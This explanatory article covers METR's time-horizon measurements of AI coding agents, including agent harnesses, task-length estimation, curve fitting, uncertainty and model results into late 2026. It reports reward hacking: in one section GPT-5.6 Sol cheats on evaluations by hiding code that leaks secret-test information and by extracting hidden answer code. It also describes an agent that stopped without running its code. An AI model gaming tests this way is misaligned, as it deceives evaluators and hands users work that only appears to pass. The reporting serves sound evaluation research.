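# Can AI models finish multi-hour software tasks from one prompt, and how does task length limit the gains from AI coding?

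## What it means for an AI to finish a task in one prompt

A coding agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools for reading a software project's files, writing code, running it and responding to the results. A programmer starts it with a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language such as "fix this crash". Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can then work for minutes or hours without further input. If an agent could reliably finish, from one prompt, work that takes a skilled person half a day, a programmer might save most of that time. The actual saving depends on how often the agent succeeds and how long it takes to write the prompt and check the result.

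### From the prompt to the finished change

The software developer Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop, and describes coding agents as brute-force tools that can often grind their way to a solution if they have a clear goal and a way to test their progress. The loop has three layers of software. The model only produces text. A second program, the harness (some researchers call it a scaffold), reads that text for requests to use a tool. If the user's settings allow a request, the harness passes it to the operating system, which carries it out. In an example from UT Austin's 2026 lecture *Coding agent fundamentals*, the model requests a test run, the computer runs the tests, and a line reporting two failures and fourteen passes goes into the text that the model receives next.

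The lecture also gives an example of a short prompt, in which a user asks the agent to fix the handling of empty searches and run the relevant checks. The agent may then search the project for the code in question, run the tests for empty searches, list its changes to a file, run two programs that check for style and type errors, and finally run the whole test suite. It edits the code between these commands. Osmani's *Plan-Act-Observe Loop* compares this cycle to a developer writing some code, running it, reading the error message and fixing the fault. When a test fails, the agent uses the output in its next step, and it may repeat the cycle dozens of times before it stops.

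Harnesses differ in how they pick each step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested most models in a basic harness. The model writes a single command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. The paper used a more elaborate harness for one model, which first wrote a plan, then proposed three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it, and scored all six twice. The harness then ran the command with the best average score.

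A weak point of both designs is that the model normally decides when the work is done. The Texas lecture describes an agent built by the software company LangChain that wrote a solution, reread its code, judged it satisfactory and stopped without running it. LangChain then made several changes to the harness, and the most helpful was a rule that the agent must run a check before finishing. So "the agent finished" may mean only that the loop ended, and someone else has to establish whether the task is finished.

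### Three different amounts of time

Hours come into discussions of coding agents in three ways, and people often mistake one for another.

Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the work, so it stays the same whichever agent attempts the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses it to measure difficulty. In the task set that Kwa and colleagues used, finding and fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a skilled person nine minutes, and rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs about thirty times faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours. The parts of a long task must depend on one another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving a thousand separate one-hour math problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. Debugging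 a complex system does count as a long task, because each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Task length is a useful but imperfect proxy for difficulty, because some short tasks are much harder than others. Daniel Filan raised a version of this problem with the METR researcher David Rein in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. People who know how to solve a simple differential equation may need no longer for it than most people need to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. Models already had plenty of expert knowledge and still failed at fairly mundane tasks with many steps, so the time an expert needs may come closer to measuring how much sustained action a task requires. He called this an open area.

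Agent runtime is the time the agent spends in its loop. When the agent succeeds, runtime is usually much shorter than the task length. METR estimates that agents work several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions, look up less and often write in one pass what a person would write in several. But a slow test suite, or an agent that keeps trying the same broken fix, can make the runtime long.

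METR's best-known chart plots the task lengths that AI models can manage. MIT Technology Review judged that readers often misinterpreted it because its measures are complicated, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The most common mistake is to read the chart's hours as the time a model runs unattended. OpenAI has published figures for both task length and running time. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives task length, describing tasks by the days a skilled researcher would need. OpenAI has also counted 3.1 "agent workdays" for every human workday in its research organization, a figure that adds up runtime, according to Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026). That figure would rise if researchers ran more agents in parallel, even if those agents achieved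 nothing.

The third quantity is the human time that delegation takes, mainly the overhead of writing the instruction and checking the result. METR (2026) also includes waiting for the agent and writing some of the code by hand, and notes that measuring all this would require screen recordings or detailed logs from the programmer's tools. Waiting is hard to count because a programmer who does other work in the meantime loses little time. Checking is easier to time. When Kwa and colleagues had people grade attempted fixes to the team's own software, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes per attempt and outside contractors took 8. Those fixes were mostly small, and a change to thirty files would take far longer to review.

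### Whose two hours?

The measured length of a task depends on who is timed doing it. Rein says that timing random people wouldn't be very informative, so METR times people with experience in the relevant field. Their times can still vary widely. Rein guesses that writing a short script to process a small table of data might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes and a junior one fifteen to thirty.

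Familiarity with the project can matter more than seniority. Context here means what a worker already knows about the project, such as where things are, why they were built that way, which tools the team uses and what it agreed last month. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors, who had low context, real problems from one of METR's own code repositories and compared their times with those of the repository's high-context maintainers. A maintainer took 5 minutes to repair a data pipeline that crashed with a missing-file error, while a contractor took 81. A flaw in a statistical procedure took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes. The contractors were competent professionals, but they lost time on questions such as what a particular tool was for. Over the four problems with times for both groups, they took roughly 5 to 18 times as long.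 Four problems from one repository are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes someone new to the project. The people it times get generally the same written instructions as the agent and have no history with the project, and METR advises reading its "two-hour task" as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. If the ratio above held generally, the project's own maintainer would finish such a task in between 7 and 24 minutes, and could save at most that much time by handing it to an AI.

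### What counts as one prompt

One-prompt completion means that an agent finishes a task from a single instruction, with no further messages from a human. The agent may run the tests twenty times and rewrite its code after each failure, and the result still counts because no human stepped in. The prompt can be a specification of several pages, and many projects also keep a file of standing instructions (how to run the tests, which conventions to follow) that the agent reads at the start of every session. Somebody wrote that file, so a one-prompt task can involve more human effort than the prompt suggests.

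In this strict sense, an agent has not finished a task in one prompt if it asks a clarifying question, if the user corrects it while it is working (for example, by telling it to stop and show its changes or to try a smaller one), or if the user approves a plan before editing begins. All three are legitimate ways to work with an agent. The Texas lecture recommends inviting clarifying questions, and its sample prompt asks for a fix to the empty-search crash and tells the agent to ask before it changes how users call the program. The lecture also recommends that a careful user make two decisions, whether to approve the plan and whether to accept the finished change. One-prompt completion removes only the first.

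METR runs each agent six times on each task, always from a fresh start, and uses the share of attempts that succeed. Each attempt starts from one prompt, so this share estimates how likely a single try is to succeed. Keeping the best of six attempts would measure something different. An agent that succeeds half the time would then produce at least one good result in about 98% of cases, if its failures were independent. They may well not be, since an agent that misunderstands a task once is apt to misunderstand it again. Someone or something must also pick out the good attempt.

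METR's tests contain no tasks in which the agent and a human go back and forth, so they more or less measure one-prompt completion. They don't show how the same agents would do if they could consult a colleague.

### One feature, three routes

Suppose a customer asks a small company to add a button to its invoice web page that downloads the invoices as a spreadsheet. The developer who has maintained the code for years could add it in two hours. A freelancer new to the code might need ten, so by METR's convention this is a ten-hour task. These figures are invented.

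In the first route the developer writes the feature by hand and spends the two hours.

In the second case, the developer spends ten minutes writing a prompt and then lets the agent work alone. The agent finds the page that lists the invoices, writes the export, adds tests, fixes one that fails and stops after 25 minutes. The developer then spends 20 minutes trying the button and reading the code. If the feature works correctly, it has taken half an hour of human time. But suppose the spreadsheet includes cancelled invoices, which the company never shows to customers. Everyone on the team knows that rule, but nobody wrote it down, and the developer left it out of the prompt (researchers call such a prompt underspecified). The agent's tests pass because none of them checks for cancelled invoices. If the developer discards the agent's work and writes the feature by hand, the total comes to two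 and a half hours, longer than if they had never delegated it. Often a developer would repair the draft instead, which would take a total of between half an hour and two and a half hours.

In the third route, the developer asks for a plan first, spends five minutes reading it, and notices the issue of the cancelled invoices. The developer spends another 15 minutes monitoring the work and pointing the agent to existing code for formatting dates. With the same ten minutes of writing and 20 minutes of checking, the developer spends 50 minutes in total.

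| Route | Agent runtime | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | none | 120 minutes |
| One prompt, result accepted | 25 minutes | 30 minutes |
| One prompt, result discarded, then by hand | 25 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Delegated with guidance | 35 minutes | 50 minutes |

On these numbers, a single prompt is the fastest method when it works. On average, it is faster than writing the feature by hand if it succeeds more than one time in four. It is faster than guiding the AI only if it succeeds more than five times in six, a threshold that assumes guidance always works and would be lower if guidance sometimes failed.

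### Why "can it do multi-hour tasks?" is incomplete

Few people would rely on an agent that finishes only 5% of ten-hour tasks, even though it can, in a sense, do ten-hour tasks. Researchers therefore attach a success rate to any statement about length. They most often use the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model is estimated to succeed half the time. A 50% success rate is convenient for measurement but too low for many uses. METR warns that people can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than a model's time horizon, since some work is worth automating only if it goes right at least 98% of the time, particularly where errors are serious and hard to spot.

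Two tasks that each take the same person four hours can still differ greatly in how much of the information the agent needs the prompt includes. METR's tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained by design, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. A request like the invoice button depends on unwritten rules and on what a customer will find useful.

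Someone also has to decide what counts as done. For the repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues had reviewers give each change one of four grades: 0 if it needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed minor corrections before the team could adopt it, 0.75 if it had only trivial faults, and 1 if the team could take it as it stood. The contractor who spent 113 minutes on the statistical flaw got 0.25, which a team that wants finished work would count as a failure, even if a team willing to make corrections would consider it a decent start. Maintainers agreed with one another more than contractors did, with scores that correlated at about 0.9, compared with only 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors. An automatic test would be more consistent than either group, but it checks only what its author thought to include.

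One answerable version of the question is how often a particular agent, given one prompt, fixes a bug that would take a newcomer four hours and does it well enough that the project's maintainers would adopt the fix unchanged.

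## How researchers turn task length into a success rate

METR estimates a model's chance of success at any task length by timing people on a fixed set of tasks, running the model on the same tasks, and fitting a curve to the results. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of their paper on software tasks. The resulting figure, such as "12 hours", is an estimate, though people often quote it as a direct measurement. For the strongest models, it depends on a few dozen long tasks and on choices about how to fit the curve.

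### Choosing the tasks

METR's current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks from three sources. Software Atomic Actions supplies 66 single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. HCAST supplies 157 longer tasks, which take from about a minute to about 30 hours. The other five come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research problems, and METR counts each as eight hours.

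An HCAST task comes with starting files, such as code or data, and instructions that run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. Kwa and colleagues checked that the instructions were sufficient by having at least one person complete each task. Some tasks are scored on a continuous scale, such as how far the agent reduces a machine learning model's error. For these, they set a threshold at human performance and counted anything below it as a failure, so an agent that gets most of the way to the threshold scores the same as one that does nothing.

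These requirements make the tasks fair to both people and models, but unlike a random sample of work. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, and it acknowledges that this could bias the selection. AI companies also train their models on tasks that a computer can score, so a suite of such tasks may resemble that training more than ordinary work does, and overstate how well the models would do ordinary work. Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task. When METR applied the same method to other fields, it found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

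### Timing people

METR pays contractors to attempt the tasks, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other contractors. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. For the original paper, Kwa and colleagues had 558 timed attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of them successful.

For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete the task successfully. This gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR estimates that ordinary averages would make its task lengths about 25% longer. In RE-Bench, however, people tried to get the best score they could in the time available, so the length is fixed at eight hours and the threshold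 for success is the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours.

METR leaves out people's failed attempts when it calculates task length, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But if someone works for six hours without success, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. Ignoring these attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

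METR had no valid human completion time for 29% of the 228 tasks, sometimes because too few people succeeded, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis from the University of California, Berkeley. METR uses an expert's estimate for those tasks.

### Running the models

METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks to choose a harness and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main suite, with a limit on time and on the amount of text in each run. The original paper used about eight runs per task. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have exploited a flaw in the test, and several human reviewers check those runs before the scores become final.

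An agent's six attempts at a task tend to have the same outcome. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, although its 50% horizon was in the middle of that range. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If each attempt were an independent draw from the success rate that the fitted curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would all succeed or all fail, but 83% did. So a 50% success rate at some length mostly means that the model can do about half of the tasks of that length. If an agent fails at one of these tasks, a second try with the same prompt is more likely to fail than to succeed.

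### Fitting the curve

Task length turns out to be a good predictor of success within METR's suite. In the original data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks in the average success rate of all the models. METR therefore describes each model by an S-shaped curve, which Nguyen and Fithian write as:

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task length. The fraction p/(1−p) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, called the log-odds. The number α reflects how capable the model is overall, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles.

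METR chooses the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It also gives similar tasks less weight. The suite has about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

To find the horizon at some success rate q, put q in place of p and solve for the task length, T(q):

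log2 T(q) = (α − log(q/(1−q)))/β

At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so log2 T(50%) is just α/β. This gives every other horizon in terms of the 50% horizon:

T(q) = T(50%) × 2^(−log(q/(1−q))/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and β is 0.6. At 80% the odds are 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, which means that the 80% horizon is 2.31 halvings below the 50% horizon. Two to the power 2.31 is about 5, so the 80% horizon is about 2 hours. The same curve gives these other values:

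| Predicted success rate | Task length |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 hours |
| 35% | 20 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 65% | 5 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

The slope in this example is close to what Kwa and colleagues found for the models of early 2025, whose 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than their 50% horizons. Slopes differ between models, though. METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That is a factor of ten, and implies a β of about 0.4. (METR's own formula uses natural logarithms of task length as well, so it would give the slope in the example as 0.87 instead of 0.6.)

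Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, it can't fit the easy tasks and the hard tasks separately. If a new model does better than its predecessor on very long tasks and the same on everything else, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall. METR says that its 80% horizons are therefore not fully independent of its 50% horizons, and that it computed the 80% figures as something of an afterthought.

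The curve also can't show why success falls with length. A model's chance of failing might change as it works through a task, or longer tasks might be harder in other ways. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that results from tasks of different lengths can't separate these two possibilities.

### The shortage of long tasks

METR calculates how uncertain each horizon is by resampling. It draws a random selection of task families, then of tasks within those families, then of runs of those tasks, and refits the curve. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

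The interval is so wide because the suite had very few tasks left that the model usually failed. Researchers need plenty of these to find the length at which a model's success rate drops to half. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

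METR also had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the other 26. Its analysis of tasks with both measured and estimated times suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could plausibly be a four-hour task. Measured times are noisy too, with about 80% of individual attempts within a factor of three of the true length.

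Errors this large probably don't cancel out for the longest tasks, because the tasks with the longest listed times are more likely than others to be overestimates. METR tried to correct for this in a March 2026 note on its modelling choices. It added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to the case with no noise. With the usual type of curve, the correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%. METR is very unsure about this result and says it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A cruder test, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%.

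With so few tasks, the measured horizon depends heavily on which ones are in the suite. The blogger shash42 complained in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that the original suite had only six samples between two and four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests, so a company could lengthen its models' measured horizons by training them on such contests. METR found that removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks, on which the model did extremely well. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. METR found no sign that the model had memorized them and suspects that the drop is mainly due to the small number of tasks.

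The change from the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 was another test of this. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals. The added long tasks also made the results for strong models somewhat more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

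Adding longer tasks would help, although it isn't clear how long a task the method can handle. Cotra argues that a one-hour debugging task is nearly impossible to divide between people, while a month of software work can usually be split among several people working at once. METR wants tasks that don't split easily, and there may not be many that take a month. It has since developed a new set of tasks, TH2, which appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues.

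### The choice of curve

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, a standard technique called regularization, but the penalty was strong enough to make every curve too shallow. For a strong model, most of the data comes from tasks that it usually completes. A shallow curve through those points falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the error lengthened the 50% horizons of the best models. It also generally shortened 80% horizons. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

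Failures on very short tasks can also distort a model's measured ability on day-long ones. The S-shaped curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail at a very short task, but in practice models occasionally do. These failures are so improbable under a steep curve that the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to accommodate them. METR tested the effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task below 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

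METR then tried about a dozen other ways of drawing the curve. Some allowed for occasional failures at easy tasks, and others used a simple moving average or assumed only that the curve falls. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave a shorter 50% horizon than METR's standard method, and nearly all stayed within its confidence interval. A method that gave every model the same slope best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. This suggests that the suite has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model, which is another reason to be careful with 80% horizons. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

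### Where longer tasks are hardly any harder

All of these curves use human time to measure difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested how well that works by estimating difficulty from the AI models' results. Their main statistical model gives each AI an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the gap between the two. It then fits a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. METR's formula instead assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

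The line is close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Within those limits, a task that takes a person ten times as long is barely harder for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours would be, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that the flat stretch wasn't an artifact of the fit, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their models predicted better than METR's straight line on all 12 measures. The improvement came mostly from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so this criticism barely changes the estimates for AIs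 that can do tasks of several hours.

It does matter for interpreting past progress, and perhaps future progress. Nguyen and Fithian note that tasks longer than a day could contain another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, and the current suite has no data to show whether they do. They also found that their ability scores, after rescaling, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore measure the models' relative capabilities well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

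### Horizons are less certain than their growth rate

Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects every model's horizon, but it affects the growth rate much less. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty through METR's whole calculation.

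Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts as evidence about task length raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. For example, if the people METR timed were 2.3 times as fast as typical professionals, a published horizon of 10 hours would correspond to about 23 hours of a typical professional's time.

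Correcting for failed attempts lengthens the horizon by about as much as METR's correction for noise in task lengths shortened it for Opus 4.6. Nobody seems to have made both corrections together, so it's hard to say whether the published horizons are too long or too short.

Errors that grow with task length could still distort the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data. If METR did, the hard tasks look shorter than they should, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. METR has similarly warned that systematic errors in its estimated times for the longest tasks could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was. The growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, horizons doubled every 165 days with the original suite and every 131 days with Time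 Horizon 1.1.

A robust past growth rate also does not reliably predict future growth. Moss fitted four reasonable models of progress to METR's data. They matched the existing results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

For work that has to be right nearly every time, a 99% horizon would be more useful than a 50% one. The formula can be used to calculate one, such as the 3 minutes in the worked example, but the result depends on the curve's fit to easy tasks, which METR knows is poor.

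Measuring success rates near 99% accurately would take far more data. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. Even then the estimate would be rough, because a model with a true failure rate of 1% would fail only about three of the 300. Eight such bands would require 2,400 tasks, more than ten times the present suite. The tasks would also have to vary as much as real work does, or the suite might not include the kind of task the model fails.

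Faulty tasks are an even bigger problem for measuring high reliability. If 2% of the tasks had broken scoring or unfair instructions, no model could score above 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model would be zero. The same faults would barely change the 50% horizon. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but this is a guess, because nobody has built the tasks needed to check it.

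### When the model breaks the rules

In June 2026, a decision about how to score cheating changed one model's horizon more than any of the statistical choices above. METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1 and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

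The estimate depends on what to do with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of the three ways to treat cheating runs is satisfactory. Counting them as failures may understate a model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

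The standard method is probably the most relevant for someone who wants to delegate work, since code that only fools the tests is useless to them. However, it measures something slightly different from what METR set out to measure. The result depends on both what the model can do and how often it chooses a forbidden shortcut, and METR thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often it does so. The same model might therefore have a different horizon with a different prompt.

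METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-run trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

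## How models score on tasks of several hours or more

METR's 50% time horizon for the best models rose from about two seconds in 2019 to about 12 hours in February 2026. By November 2026, the strongest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Their 80% horizons are much shorter. The lengths of the longest tasks are mostly estimates. Models have rebuilt whole programs that would take an engineer weeks, but they did poorly on the few METR tasks that require judgment.

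### From two seconds to two hours

In METR's estimates, OpenAI's GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of about 2 seconds in February 2019. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023. Nguyen and Fithian's example of a task that long is looking up a fact on Google. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. The horizon doubled twelve times in six and a half years, or once every six or seven months.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Task suite |
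|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | under 1 second | original |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds | original |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | under 1 minute | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | original |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | original |
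| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | about 70 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | – | Time Horizon 1.1 |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which collected them when GPT-5 came out. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models when it enlarged its task suite, partly because some older models were no longer available and others would have needed a substantially different harness, so the table mixes results from both suites. On the larger suite, GPT-5's horizon was about three and a half hours, so Opus 4.6's was between three and four times as long, rather than five times as the table suggests.

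Models' time horizons have been growing faster. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at roughly 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The post described this as only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Very fast progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that August, and GPT-5 was well short of that.

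A few months later, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated from the enlarged suite that horizons were growing even faster, about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The post attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at practice tasks. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of spending on computing power and companies could no longer scale it up so quickly.

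### The first half of 2026

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 63 minutes. In March 2026, it corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% estimate to about 12 hours and raised the 80% estimate to about 70 minutes.

Even the corrected figure surprised people who follow these measurements closely. In mid-January, when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon by the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because growth might have sped up. Cotra gave a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In February, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, half the median forecast. Cotra did not take that number literally because the estimate was so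 noisy, but concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

The 80% horizon has grown less than the 50% horizon. It was about a fifth as long for o3 and GPT-5, but only a tenth as long for Opus 4.6. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* called the divergence weird, since the two horizons had historically moved together. Much of it may come from a few failures on very short tasks, which flatten the curve. Without them, the ratio is close to the old one. If so, Opus 4.6 was about as dependable on tasks of an hour or two as earlier progress would suggest. The failures on short tasks would still matter to someone who delegates many small tasks.

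The choice of success rate can also change how accurate a forecast looks. In a reply to tdo's post, a LessWrong user argued that GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress in which that horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon in February 2026 was 70 minutes, still far below four hours, although the 50% horizon had grown very quickly.

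Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, exceeded the range that the suite could measure. METR estimated its 50% horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wider and contains this one entirely. Because both models attempted the same tasks, a direct comparison is more reliable than the overlap suggests, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

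This was the last point on the old chart. METR cautions that the chart was never a complete record of the most capable models, and in May the chart had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol also gave no robust figure, because the model cheated. METR's *February 2026 progress report* had already said that longer tasks were needed.

### Longer tasks in the November 2026 update

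On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from the new suite, TH2. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks the best models can finish was doubling about every 3.6 months.

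The work-week figure has no stated success rate. METR's headline horizons use 50%, so the figure probably means that GPT-6 Astra succeeds about half the time on tasks of around 40 hours. If its 80% horizon is a tenth to a fifth of that, as with earlier models, it would be four to eight hours. This is a guess based on older models and a different task suite, but it's a better starting point than 40 hours for deciding what to delegate.

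Forty hours is about what the earlier trend would have predicted. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, and three doublings of 3.6 months each would bring that to 40 hours by October 2026. Cotra had given only a one-in-five chance that the horizon would pass 40 hours by the end of 2026. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a slowdown that had not appeared by November 2026, although its prediction runs to 2027.

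The new doubling time is about 110 days, compared with 131 days for models since 2023 on Time Horizon 1.1. This is weak evidence that growth has sped up again. When METR last changed its task suite, from the original to Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time fell by 34 days with no change in the models, so the new tasks could easily explain a further drop of about 21 days.

Most of the human times in TH2 are estimates, probably in large part because timing professionals is expensive. For the old suite, METR typically had about four timed attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. At that rate, a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of professional work, or more if some people failed, and a suite needs dozens of such tasks.

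If these estimates are no more accurate than those for the old suite, a task listed at 40 hours might take anywhere from 10 to 160. Errors would matter most if they were all in the same direction. If METR's experts consistently listed week-long tasks at twice their real length, the true horizon would be 20 hours instead of 40. But because the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, even that error would put the estimate only 3.6 months ahead of the true value.

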